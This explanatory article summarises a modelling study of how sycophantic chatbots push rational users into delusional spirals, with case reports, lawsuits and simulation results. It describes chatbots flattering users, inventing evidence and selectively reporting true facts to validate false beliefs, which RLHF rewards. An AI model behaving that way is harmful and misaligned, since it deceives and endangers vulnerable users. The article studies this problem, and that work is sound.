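# How sycophantic chatbots that state only true facts can still cause delusional spiraling: the MIT and University of Washington model

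## Delusional spirals, sycophancy and the hope that accuracy would prevent them

A chatbot that tends to agree with its user can make even a perfectly rational person nearly certain of a false belief. Restricting the chatbot to true statements makes this less common but does not prevent it, because the chatbot can still choose which facts to mention. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from thousands of simulated conversations.

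Reports of delusional spirals began to appear in 2025. A delusional spiral is a conversation in which the user's confidence in a false belief grows over time. Allan Brooks, for example, thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, and Eugene Torres, an accountant, thought he was living in a false universe. The researchers at MIT and the University of Washington were responding to these reports.

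Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, described one case in clinical detail. A man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and then started asking it for advice about himself. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. He entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily, but staff gave him benzodiazepines against his will. Seven months after leaving, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

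Østergaard takes the case as support for the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But one patient's history cannot rule out the reverse, that the patient spent long hours with the chatbot because mania was setting in, and the medical literature has few other reports for comparison. A simulation has an advantage here because the experimenter can remove the chatbot's agreeableness, keep everything else the same and run the conversation again.

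### A disputed name

Journalists often call the phenomenon "AI psychosis". The name asserts a diagnosis and a cause at once, and both are open to dispute.

In psychiatry, psychosis includes hallucinations and disorganised thinking as well as delusions, whereas the chatbot reports focus on false beliefs. The press uses the term even more loosely. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, applies it to delusional, paranoid and suicidal crises.

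Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, has treated twelve patients who went to hospital in such a state. In remarks reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he says the technology may not introduce the delusion: the person presents it as reality, and the computer accepts it and reflects it back. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the same university, says in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* that troubling cases are rare and more likely in people who already have mental health problems. He adds that they can also occur in people who have none, typically after many hours of use at the expense of sleep, food and company.

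The headline of the American Psychological Association's *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026) puts the phrase in quotation marks. Some psychiatrists have proposed "amplification spiral" instead. According to Dupré's *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (2026), they attribute the effect to a combination of the chatbot's mirroring of the user's language, its highly personalised content and its reluctance to contradict. Chandra and colleagues isolate only the last of these. The term "delusional spiral" suits their purpose because it leaves the diagnosis open and describes only how a belief changes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) also uses it.

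### How many cases

Chandra and colleagues cited almost 300 cases, at least 14 linked deaths and 5 wrongful death suits, all from press reports of late 2025. The case count came from the Human Line Project, a support group that Canadian Etienne Brisson set up after a relative's crisis. By May 2026 the group had gathered 414 cases from 31 countries, according to a BBC report that Hiru News republished.

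The group's method limits what anyone can infer from that number. The group collected stories through Reddit messages and an online form, according to an NPR report carried by the public radio station WAER (2026). The count therefore includes only people who came forward because they or their relatives recognised what had happened. It is also not independent of the research, since Brisson told The Logic that the group had referred 12 of the 19 people whose cases Moore and colleagues studied.

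OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. That was around half a million people a week, though NPR could not verify the figure, and signs in a chat log are not a diagnosis. This estimate and the several hundred volunteered stories measure different things, and the true number of delusional spirals is unknown.

Lawsuits over chatbots have multiplied, though they are hard to interpret. Pierre told Psychiatric Times (2026) that at least ten suits had been filed against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025. They concerned ten people, seven of whom had died by suicide. Many more followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026 alone. The attorneys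 general list encouraging paranoia and delusions among the harms, and they treat the flattery as a way of making users dependent.

But only some of these suits concern delusional spirals. One of the private complaints is about children's data. In two others, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works say that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them with psychosis, according to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026). Thirty further suits that the law firm Edelson (2026) announced in September do not belong in this count because they concern a mass shooting in Canada. Death totals also depend on which cases are included. The AI Incident Database lists at least eight deaths for ChatGPT alone.

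### Two different faults

Sycophancy is a chatbot's bias towards replies that agree with or validate what the user has said. In computer science, a hallucination is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact. Checking a sentence against the facts can reveal a hallucination, but detecting sycophancy requires comparing the whole reply with what the user said first and with what the chatbot could have said instead.

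Suppose a user with no mathematical training tells a chatbot that she has discovered a polynomial formula that always produces prime numbers. She has tested it on the first thirty whole numbers and got a prime every time. The chatbot replies that Srinivasa Ramanujan had no degree when he wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1913, and that Yitang Zhang was a little-known lecturer when he proved a famous theorem about primes in 2013. It adds that an arbitrary formula would be very unlikely to give thirty primes in a row.

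A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in this reply. But the chatbot has left out the polynomial n² + n + 41, which gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39 and then fails at 40, where the result is 1,681, or 41 × 41. It has also left out an old theorem that settles the matter: apart from constants, no polynomial with whole-number coefficients gives a prime for every whole number. As a result, the user is thinking of Ramanujan when she should be thinking of that theorem.

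If the chatbot had added that mathematicians know of no such formula that fails, it would have hallucinated as well as flattered. Misdating Zhang's proof to 2003 would have been a hallucination but not flattery. Chandra and colleagues point out that the two faults often occur together in practice, since inventing evidence is an easy way to please someone.

### Why chatbots flatter

Sycophancy comes largely from how developers turn a program that predicts text into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better, or they collect ratings from users. They train a second program, the reward model, to predict these judgments. Then they adjust the chatbot so its replies get higher predicted scores.

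This process can produce flattery without anyone asking for it. People often give higher ratings to replies they find agreeable and spend more time with chatbots that agree with them, so the score comes to reflect agreement as well as usefulness or correctness. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, gives the same explanation in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*: "models get rewarded for aligning with responses that people like".

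A slight preference for agreement among raters can make a chatbot agree far more often. Suppose raters choose an agreeing reply over an equally good disagreeing one 55 times in 100. The reward model will learn to score agreement a little higher, and a chatbot that only maximised the score would then agree every time, rather than 55% of the time. Developers usually keep chatbots well short of that extreme by penalising them for drifting too far from their earlier behaviour, but training still favours agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT agree with users excessively, even when what they said was deeply flawed.

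Penalising false statements does not remove the incentive to agree with the user either. When several replies are true, the one that agrees with the user may still get the best rating.

### Bayesian updating in odds

Whether true facts can mislead a careful person depends on what careful reasoning is. Chandra and colleagues use the standard of Bayesian updating, which means revising a belief by how much likelier the new evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. The arithmetic is simplest in odds. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a belief correspond to a probability of 3/4, and the rule for changing them is:

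new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the belief is false)

A user who has no idea whether a vaccine is safe starts with odds of 1 to 1. Suppose, as in the simulations, that a random news item about the vaccine is reassuring with probability 3/5 if the vaccine is safe and 2/5 if it is dangerous. One reassuring item multiplies her odds of safety by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 3/2, which takes them to 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. A second takes them to 9 to 4, about 69%. If an alarming item then follows, it multiplies the odds by 2/3 and returns them to 3 to 2. Reassuring and alarming items cancel one for one, so her final belief depends only on how many more she sees of one kind than the other.

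### Why true facts seemed enough

This arithmetic makes accuracy look like a sufficient safeguard. If the vaccine is safe and the user reads 100 random items, she can expect about 60 reassuring ones and 40 alarming ones. By this reference's own calculation, the 20 extra reassuring items multiply her odds in favour of the truth by (3/2)²⁰, to roughly 3,300 to 1. An unlucky run of alarming items may mislead her for a while, but the error is less likely to last as she reads more.

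Chandra and colleagues describe the corresponding hope for chatbots. If a sycophantic chatbot misleads people by making up evidence to please them, then one that cannot make anything up, for instance because it looks up and cites its sources, should not be able to mislead them. It can pass on only true information, and with enough of it the user should be able to work out what is true. They also give a less obvious reason for optimism. The chatbot can select only from the facts that happen to be available, and the opinion it tries to support may change from one message to the next. One might expect the randomness in both to outweigh any effect of the selection.

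The hope is also attractive because accuracy is easier to check than balance. A developer can check each statement against a source and penalise the chatbot for false ones. Checking individual statements doesn't reveal whether the selection of facts is one-sided. To judge that, the developer needs some view of what a balanced reply would have contained.

But the 3,300 to 1 depends on the items being chosen at random. Multiplying by 3/2 for each reassuring item and by 2/3 for each alarming one is correct only if an item's chance of reaching the user doesn't depend on whether it is reassuring or alarming. A chatbot that picks items to suit what she has just said breaks that condition without stating anything false. If she doesn't know it is doing this, she will keep multiplying by the same numbers.

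## The model with a chatbot that may invent evidence

Chandra and colleagues built their model around a simulated user who reasons perfectly from the chatbot's replies but is wrong about how the chatbot chooses them. The conversation is about a single yes-or-no question, and in each round the user voices one opinion and gets one reply.

### One round of conversation

The question is about a fact, H, which can be 0 or 1. In the paper's example, H = 1 means that vaccines are safe and H = 0 means that they are dangerous. The true value is always 1. The user doesn't know this, and the chatbot need not know it either. Each round has four steps:

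1. The user voices an opinion, which she draws at random from her current belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are safe, she speaks for safety 70% of the time and for danger 30% of the time. She might begin with "I'm having doubts about the flu shot".
2. The chatbot privately draws k pieces of data that bear on the question. Chandra and colleagues compare these to the day's headlines. One headline might be that a new study finds a link between vaccines and autism, or that it finds none. Another might be that a child had a severe allergic reaction to this year's flu shot, or just a mildly sore arm.
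3. The chatbot reports one headline to the user.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule and takes the new belief into the next round.

The versions of the chatbot differ only in the third step. An impartial chatbot picks one of its headlines at random and reports it truthfully. An inventing sycophant picks the reply that will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she just voiced, whether or not the reply is true.

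Suppose the user has voiced doubts, and the day's headlines are that the study found no link and that a child had a severe allergic reaction. The impartial chatbot is equally likely to report either. The inventing sycophant will either truthfully report the allergic reaction or falsely claim that the study found a link. These replies support her doubts equally well. Because the sycophant can invent headlines, it always has a validating reply.

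Real chatbots don't flatter in every sentence, so the model includes a sycophancy rate, π, which is the probability that the chatbot chooses a given reply to validate the user instead of replying impartially. At π = 0 the chatbot is always impartial, and at π = 1 it always validates the user. Chandra and colleagues cite 50% to 70% as a rough estimate of π for leading chatbots.

The user in this version is naive, meaning that she updates by Bayes' rule but assumes the chatbot is impartial.

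For the simulations, the researchers gave the user an initial confidence of 50% and the chatbot two headlines per round (k = 2). As in the earlier example, each headline is reassuring with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous. (The paper's headline example assigns 1 to the alarming versions, but its simulation settings assign 1 to the value that favours safety.) A conversation lasts 100 rounds. The researchers raised π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting.

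They then counted catastrophic delusional spirals, in which the user's confidence in the false hypothesis reaches 99% at any point in the 100 rounds. A spiral counts even if she later recovers, because 99% stands for the confidence at which a person might do something dangerous, such as cancel a vaccination appointment.

The researchers chose these values arbitrarily but tried to keep them plausible. They report that other values change the overall rates but not the pattern. For example, a user who starts out more confident in the truth spirals less often with every version of the chatbot.

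### Twelve misleading replies

The naive user treats each reply as a randomly chosen headline, so she multiplies her odds of safety by 3/2 or 2/3 as before, and only the difference between the number of alarming and reassuring replies matters. A catastrophic spiral requires 99% confidence in the falsehood, or odds of 99 to 1 against safety. She reaches it when the misleading, alarming replies outnumber the reassuring ones by twelve, which gives odds of (3/2)¹², or about 130 to 1 (99.2% confidence). A difference of eleven gives only about 86 to 1.

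An impartial chatbot will rarely produce that many. Since vaccines are safe, each of its replies is reassuring with probability 3/5, and the user tends to drift towards the truth. Finding the chance that she ever reaches the threshold is a standard probability problem called the gambler's ruin. Sigman (2009) explains it with an insurance company that has a reserve of i units and gains one unit a day with probability p or loses one with probability q. If p is more than half, the company eventually goes bankrupt with probability (q/p)ⁱ. The user's reserve is twelve replies, so her chance is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. Over only 100 rounds it is about 0.7%. Both figures are this reference's own calculations, and they fit the paper's description of the impartial rate as very low but not quite zero.

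The low figure doesn't depend on how strong the headlines are. When vaccines are safe, an impartial reply multiplies the user's odds in favour of danger by 2/3 with probability 3/5 and by 3/2 with probability 2/5. The average multiplier is 1, as it is for headlines of any strength, so the odds, which start at 1, stay at 1 on average. If more than one user in 99 reached odds of 99 to 1, the average would be above 1. A Bayesian user who starts undecided and reads impartially chosen facts therefore has at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% sure of something false.

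This guarantee fails if the user is wrong about how the facts reach her. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) points out that this can mislead her even if she doesn't tend to look for confirming evidence herself.

### How the feedback loop works

With a sycophantic chatbot, the next reply depends partly on what the user already believes. If c is her current confidence that vaccines are safe, then:

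chance that the next reply is reassuring = (1 − π) × 3/5 + π × c

The first term comes from impartial replies, which reflect the actual headlines. The second comes from sycophantic replies, which are reassuring only when she has just spoken in favor of safety, which she does with probability c.

Suppose π = 0.8. The user's confidence in safety, c, starts at 1/2, and the next reply is reassuring with probability 52%. If she gets two alarming replies, her confidence falls to 31%. She then voices doubts more often, and the chance of a reassuring reply drops to 37%. After six more alarming replies than reassuring ones, it is 18%. With an impartial chatbot it would still be 60%, the rate she would expect if vaccines were safe. She treats every alarming reply as new evidence about vaccines, although by this stage most of them are responses to her own doubts.

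By this reference's own calculation, the formula also gives a tipping point. The user drifts towards the falsehood when the chance of a reassuring reply is below one half, which happens when c, the user's confidence in safety, is less than 0.6 − 0.1/π. This threshold is 40% at π = 0.5 and 47.5% at π = 0.8. A user who starts at 50% can fall below either threshold after one or two replies.

When π is less than 1/6, there is no tipping point. At π = 0.1, for example, the chance of a reassuring reply never falls below 54%, however frightened the user becomes. The user still needs bad luck to become 99% confident in the falsehood, but less of it than with an impartial chatbot.

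### Results for the inventing sycophant

Even at π = 0.1, where the chatbot aims to validate the user in one reply out of ten, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common in the simulations than with the impartial chatbot. The rate rose with π and reached 0.5 at π = 1.

Chandra and colleagues present most of these rates in a graph. The table gives approximate values for 100 rounds, calculated for this reference from the published rules. The last column is for a control chatbot that invents headlines at random.

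| Sycophancy rate, or rate of random invention (π) | Inventing sycophant | Random inventor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 44% | 14% |
| 1 | 50% | 23% |

The sycophant's rate rises steeply at first and then levels off. It can't go much above one half because a chatbot that always validates the user gives her no information about vaccines. Its replies depend only on her opinions, and she starts with no leaning either way. Nearly every user becomes certain one way or the other within 100 rounds, and by symmetry half of them become certain of the falsehood.

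The paper describes the chatbot at π = 1 as always hallucinating, and it attributes the outcome to the opinion the user expresses first. Both statements are a little too strong. Some of the chatbot's replies will be true by coincidence, since an alarming headline is sometimes real, but the chatbot would have given an equally alarming reply if the headline had been false.

The user's first opinion does not settle the outcome either, because she draws a new one in every round. After one alarming reply she is still 40% confident in safety, and she may well voice that view next. By this reference's own calculation, users at π = 1 end up on the side they voiced first about 74% of the time. Once one side is three replies ahead, the user ends up on that side in about 97% of cases. If she always voiced the view she thought more likely, her first opinion would decide the outcome.

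The spiral can also be very fast. At π = 1, about 9% of users get twelve alarming replies in a row at the very start and are 99% sure of the falsehood after twelve rounds. With an impartial chatbot this happens to about 17 users in a million. (These too are this reference's own calculations.)

### A chatbot that invents at random

These results don't show how much of the harm comes from flattery and how much from false information. The sycophantic chatbot both agrees with the user and invents evidence, and a chatbot that invented evidence for no reason would also mislead people.

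To separate the effects of invention and flattery, the researchers simulated a control chatbot that invents evidence without flattering the user. With probability π, it picks one of the two headlines and reports it as reassuring or alarming at random. Otherwise, it reports impartially. It departs from impartial reporting as often as the sycophantic chatbot does, but what it invents does not depend on what the user has said.

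The chatbot that invents evidence at random does cause catastrophic spirals. Its invented headlines are alarming half the time, while true ones are alarming only two times in five, so the inventions weaken the user's drift towards the truth. At π = 1 the drift is gone, and the user is in effect treating coin tosses as news about vaccines. Over 100 rounds, chance fairly often produces enough alarming headlines to cause a spiral.

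But at every π above 0, the sycophant caused significantly more spirals than the random inventor. The comparison isolates the feedback loop because the two chatbots are otherwise identical. While the user's belief is at 50%, she voices each opinion equally often, so the sycophant's replies are reassuring half the time, like the random inventor's. The chatbots differ only once her belief has moved, when the sycophant is more likely to push her further in the same direction than to push her back, while the random inventor is equally likely to do either. If the sycophant's user tossed a coin to decide which opinion to voice, the two chatbots would have the same effect on her.

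At π = 0.5, catastrophic spirals are about six times as common with the loop as with random invention. The ratio is smaller at π = 1 only because random invention is itself much more harmful at that level.

### A spiral without a goal

The sycophantic chatbot chooses each reply to suit the opinion the user has just voiced and considers nothing beyond the current round. If she voices doubts in one round and confidence in the next, it supports first one and then the other, and the two replies cancel out. Chandra and colleagues are explicit that the chatbot does not have the goal of persuading her that vaccines are dangerous. Her eventual certainty develops over many such exchanges.

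The same chatbot sends different users in opposite directions. In ten randomly selected conversations that the researchers plotted at π = 0.8, some users quickly became confident of the truth and others spiralled into the falsehood. A chatbot built to spread fear of vaccines would have pushed them all the same way. By this reference's own calculation, about 56% of users at this setting escape a catastrophic spiral, nearly all of them because they become convinced that vaccines are safe. They are right, but much of their confidence comes from hearing their own opinion repeated. At π = 1 all of it does, so users who reach the true belief do so by luck.

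*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) finds the same split with a different kind of model, in which the user's log-odds change continuously. The strength of the feedback is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much she likes flattery. In the symmetric version of the model, she settles back into uncertainty when the feedback is weak. Above a critical strength, uncertainty is no longer stable, and a small initial leaning decides whether she settles into a true belief or a delusion.

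The agreement between the two models suggests that the split comes from the feedback itself and not from the details of headlines and rounds. It is not evidence about real people, since neither model was fitted to human behaviour. It also points to a practical test that Ghosh and colleagues propose, in which a user starts several separate conversations while uncertain, leans slightly one way or the other, and sees whether the chatbot offers conflicting evidence.

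Both models keep the chatbot's tendency to agree fixed, but in real products it may change because developers train chatbots on users' reactions. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes an extension by Gallacher in which sycophancy adjusts to how satisfied the user is. Spirals then develop faster, and a chatbot can become sycophantic even if nobody designed it to be.

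Other simplifications probably make the model too pessimistic. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* objects that the model reduces complex beliefs to a binary question and that real users are likely to behave very differently from an ideal reasoner. The model's user also gets information only from the chatbot. One impartial outside source would supply some of the evidence that the chatbot withholds.

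*Teacher Knows It Best* relaxes this last assumption by placing users in a social network where they also influence one another. Without intervention, the simulated users stayed in the delusional state. When the researchers made a few of the best-connected users "teachers", who learned the truth and held to it whatever their neighbours believed, the average opinion in the network eventually returned to the truth.

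## The same chatbot restricted to true statements

The obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from making up information. Chandra and colleagues tested this by simulating a factual sycophant, a chatbot that reports only true data but picks the piece that best validates the user. They left the rest of the model unchanged, including the naive user, who still assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

In the earlier example, the study found no link and a child had a severe allergic reaction. The factual sycophant reports the reaction if the user has just voiced doubts about safety and the study if she has defended it. The restriction to true statements makes a difference only when neither fact supports what she said. If she voices doubts on a day when the study found no link and the child had only a sore arm, the inventing sycophant would make up something alarming, but the factual sycophant has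 to report one of the two reassuring facts.

### The rate still rises with flattery

In the simulations, the factual sycophant caused fewer catastrophic spirals overall than the inventing sycophant or the chatbot that invents at random. The rate of these spirals still rose with π, and even at π = 0.1 it was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can validate a false belief with "carefully-selected truths" alone.

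The increase at π = 0.1 is small. By this reference's own calculation, about 1.1% of users spiral within 100 rounds, compared with 0.7% for an impartial chatbot. The researchers argue that small increases matter at scale, and they quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". Altman's figure is only a loose comparison, since few users spend 100 rounds on one disputed question. But a π of 0.1, or 10%, is far below the 50% to 70% that the researchers cite for leading chatbots.

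At those higher rates, the restriction reduces the chance of a catastrophic spiral from about 31% to about 6% at π = 0.5, and from 50% to 15% at π = 1 (own calculations again). Because most of the spirals at π = 0.5 disappear when the chatbot can no longer make things up, the model does not support the sharp contrast in United Nations University's *the echo chamber in your pocket*, which concludes from the MIT study that the danger of chatbots "is not what they get wrong" but how enthusiastically they agree.

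The factual sycophant compares less favourably with a chatbot that invents at random. At π = 1 it is safer, misleading 15% of users against 23%. At π = 0.5 the two are about level over 100 rounds, at roughly 6% and 5%, and they are still about level at π = 0.7. So at realistic rates of flattery, a chatbot that never says anything false misleads about as many users as one that chooses at random what half or more of its headlines say.

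### Why the restriction helps

The reason for both the improvement and its limits is how often the chatbot can find a true fact that suits the user. (The figures from here to the end of this part are this reference's own calculations from the published rules.)

Vaccines are safe in the model, so each of the two headlines is reassuring with probability 0.6 and alarming with probability 0.4. If the user voices doubts, the factual sycophant has a true alarming headline to report with probability 1 − 0.6², or 64%, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. If she speaks in favour of safety, the sycophant has a reassuring headline to report with probability 1 − 0.4², or 84%, compared with 60% for the impartial chatbot.

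With c again as her current confidence that vaccines are safe, this gives:

chance that the next reply is reassuring = (1 − π) × 0.6 + π × [0.84c + 0.36(1 − c)] = 0.6 − 0.24π + 0.48πc

When the user is undecided (c = 0.5), the terms in π cancel, so the chance is 60% however often the chatbot flatters her, the same as with an impartial chatbot. Her belief therefore starts out drifting towards the truth just as fast as it would with an impartial chatbot. With the sycophantic chatbot that invents facts, she had no such drift at π = 1.

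The feedback loop remains, but it is weaker. At π = 0.8, two alarming replies in a row lower the chance of a reassuring one from 60% to 53%, and a lead of six alarming replies lowers it to 44%. The corresponding figures for the sycophant that invents facts were 52%, 37% and 18%.

The threshold below which the user drifts towards the falsehood is also further away, at c = 0.5 − 0.208/π. At π = 1 it is about 29%, and she falls below it once alarming replies outnumber reassuring ones by three. At π = 0.5 it is about 8%, and alarming replies must outnumber reassuring ones by six. Many users never fall below the threshold, because their early drift carries them away from it.

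If π is below about 0.42, there is no tipping point. Even a user who is almost certain that vaccines are dangerous gets more reassuring replies than alarming ones, since the impartial replies outweigh the selected ones. She may still reach 99% confidence in the falsehood by chance, but she will eventually recover if she keeps talking. Getting back to even odds takes an average of about 75 more rounds at π = 0.1 and more than a thousand at π = 0.4, which is too many for her to recover in practice.

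With no limit on the number of rounds, a user's chance of ever having a catastrophic spiral is about 1.3% at π = 0.1, 6% at π = 0.5 and 15% at π = 1. The chances within 100 rounds are slightly lower because a few spirals take longer.

All of this protection comes from the days when the chatbot has no fact that supports the user and must report one that doesn't. A real chatbot can instead report no fact, and praise the question or ask the user to say more. Suppose the factual sycophant reported nothing whenever neither headline supported the user, and she did not treat its silence as evidence. At π = 1, her chance of a catastrophic spiral would rise from 15% to about 33%, even though the chatbot would still say nothing false.

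### The number of facts to choose from

The chatbot in the simulations has only two headlines per round. With one, it would have nothing to select from, and a factual sycophant would be exactly as safe as an impartial chatbot. Each additional headline makes it more likely that at least one true headline supports whatever the user has said. When the user holds the false view, that probability is 1 − 0.6ᵏ for k headlines, which is 64% for two, 92% for five and 99% for ten.

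The table shows this reference's own calculations of the chance that a naive user ever has a catastrophic spiral, with no limit on the number of rounds.

| Sycophancy rate (π) | Factual, 2 headlines | Factual, 5 headlines | Factual, 10 headlines | Inventing sycophant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 24% | 30% | 31% |
| 0.8 | 12% | 35% | 43% | 44% |
| 1 | 15% | 40% | 49% | 50% |

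With ten headlines, the truth restriction does almost nothing because the chatbot would rarely need to invent anything anyway. With more headlines, the tipping point also returns at much lower rates of flattery. It exists whenever π is above 0.42 with two headlines, 0.19 with five and 0.17 with ten, which is nearly the same as for the sycophant that can invent.

Chandra and colleagues published rates only for two headlines. They remark that other settings change the rates but not the pattern, and this holds here too, since the rate rises with π for any number of headlines above one. But a developer deciding whether to rely on accuracy needs to know how much it reduces the rate. The reduction ranges from large to almost none depending on the number of headlines, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. On a topic like vaccines, a chatbot that can search the web can find far more than ten true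 items.

The model supplies new facts in every round, so the chatbot never runs out. Real topics have a finite number of facts, which limits how far the chatbot can mislead a careful user who doesn't count the same fact twice. She needs twelve more alarming facts than reassuring ones to become 99% confident. If only 30 facts of this strength existed, about 12 would be alarming, and the chatbot could barely make her that confident by reporting all of those and none of the other 18. With fewer facts, it could not do so using true statements alone.

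Ghosh and colleagues go further than Chandra and colleagues by treating the factual sycophant as harder to counter than the hallucinating one. In their continuous model, retrieved evidence normally pulls the user towards the truth. The strength of this pull depends on how authentic the sources are and how much weight she gives them, so better sources can rescue the user of a hallucinating chatbot. For the factual sycophant, they replace this steady pull with evidence that always favours the user's current view, and favours it more strongly as she becomes more convinced, which adds to the feedback. Giving more weight to cited sources therefore helps the user of the hallucinating chatbot but makes things worse for the user of the factual one.

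This ranking follows from their assumptions that the factual sycophant can always find true evidence as one-sided as the user's belief, as if it had an unlimited number of headlines, and that the hallucinating chatbot keeps receiving good evidence from outside. Chandra and colleagues instead gave the factual sycophant two headlines and let the hallucinating one ignore them. The two papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about how many suitable facts a chatbot has, and neither measures this for a real chatbot.

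### A selector with a fixed goal

Philosophers of science had already modelled how an industry's selective promotion of true findings affects the beliefs of rational people. In 1954 the American tobacco companies' research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers, emphasising research that favoured the industry, some of it independent and sound. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) asked whether promoting only independent, sound research could mislead people who updated their beliefs rationally on everything they saw.

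In their model, scientists compare two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. The old one succeeds half the time. The new one is slightly better, but nobody knows that at first. In each round, every scientist who currently favours the new treatment tries it a fixed number of times, then shares the result with some colleagues, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Policy makers run no trials. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and learn from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees all the results and passes on only those that happen to make the new treatment look worse.

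The propagandist invents nothing and does not interfere with the research. Yet under many of the model's settings, the scientists became nearly certain of the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the falsehood. Weatherall and colleagues describe the process as a tug of war. On average, the scientists' reports multiply a policy maker's confidence in the truth by a factor above 1, and the propagandist's selections multiply it by a factor below 1. Policy makers tend to move toward the truth if the product of the two factors is above 1 and toward the falsehood if it is below 1. In the second case, a long scientific debate makes matters worse because it gives the propagandist more time to share results selectively.

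Several findings about how propagandists use honest research also apply to chatbots. For example, if each policy maker still listens to the same few scientists, adding more scientists mainly gives the propagandist more misleading results to pick from. Adding headlines has the same effect in the chatbot model, because it gives the chatbot more to select from.

The propagandist misled people less when the new treatment was much better than the old one, or when each scientist ran many trials, because fewer results then pointed the wrong way. With large enough studies, there was almost nothing misleading to share. Stronger evidence also protects a naive user from the factual sycophant, but only if the chatbot can't search through a lot of it for the exceptions. If each headline is right 90% of the time instead of 60%, her chance of a catastrophic spiral at π = 1 falls from 15% to about 0.4% when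 the chatbot has two headlines to choose from, by this reference's own calculation. With ten, it is still about 20%.

In a second version of the model, the propagandist runs its own honest trials and publishes only the unfavourable results. With resources for 1,000 trials, it does best to treat each one as a separate study and publish every failure. One large study would probably favour the new treatment and leave it nothing to publish. A chatbot that cites single incidents, such as one child's allergic reaction, has the same advantage over one that cites only large trials, even though every incident is real.

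The propagandist differs from the sycophant in having a fixed goal. Some of the difference in harm can be worked out by putting a propagandist into the chatbot model. Let it report an alarming true headline whenever it has one, whatever the user has said. With two headlines per round and π = 1, about 97% of naive users would have a catastrophic spiral within 100 rounds, compared with 15% for the factual sycophant. At π = 0.5 the figures would be about 36% and 6%. (These are this reference's own calculations.)

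The sycophant does less harm than the propagandist because it also helps users who lean towards the truth, as most do after a few rounds with a chatbot that reports only true facts. But a thoroughly frightened user almost always voices doubts, so the sycophant almost always looks for alarming headlines and treats her almost exactly as the propagandist would.

Selecting which true results to report can distort the evidence even when the aim is to be fair. Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a journalist who reports one real result for each side in every round. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had reported two results at random. When the evidence favours one side, showing both sides equally overrepresents the weaker one. A chatbot that gave one fact for and one against every claim would avoid the feedback loop but would still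 understate what the evidence shows.

### A chosen fact mistaken for a random one

The factual sycophant tells the user only true facts, and she applies Bayes' rule correctly to each. Her mistake is to treat "a child had an allergic reaction" and "the chatbot told me that a child had an allergic reaction" as the same evidence.

The Monty Hall puzzle depends on this distinction. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for the car behind one of them. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. If the contestant considers only that this door hides a goat, the two remaining doors look equally likely. But the host was never going to reveal the car, and taking this into account gives the door the contestant could switch to a probability of 2/3.

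Grünwald and Halpern explain in *Updating Probabilities* that you can safely ignore how someone came to tell you a fact only if you were equally likely to hear it in every situation in which it is true. The host in the Monty Hall problem violates this condition. Suppose the contestant picked door 1 and the host opened door 3, showing that the car isn't there. If the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened door 2 or door 3 and, choosing at random, would have opened door 3 only half the time.

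The factual sycophant violates the condition in the same way. Suppose the user has voiced doubts and one of the day's two headlines is about the allergic reaction. An impartial chatbot reports that headline with probability 1/2, whatever the other one is. The sycophant reports it with probability 1/2 if the other headline is alarming, but always reports it if the other is reassuring. Hearing about the reaction is therefore some evidence that the other headline was reassuring.

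The naive user gives too much weight to replies that agree with her and too little to replies that disagree. If she voices doubts about safety and gets an alarming reply, she multiplies her odds of danger by 1.5. If she knew that the chatbot always flattered her and had two headlines to choose from, she would multiply them by only 0.84/0.64, or about 1.31. If she voices the same doubts and gets a reassuring reply, she multiplies her odds of safety by 1.5. With that knowledge, she would infer that both headlines were reassuring and multiply those odds by 1.5², or 2.25.

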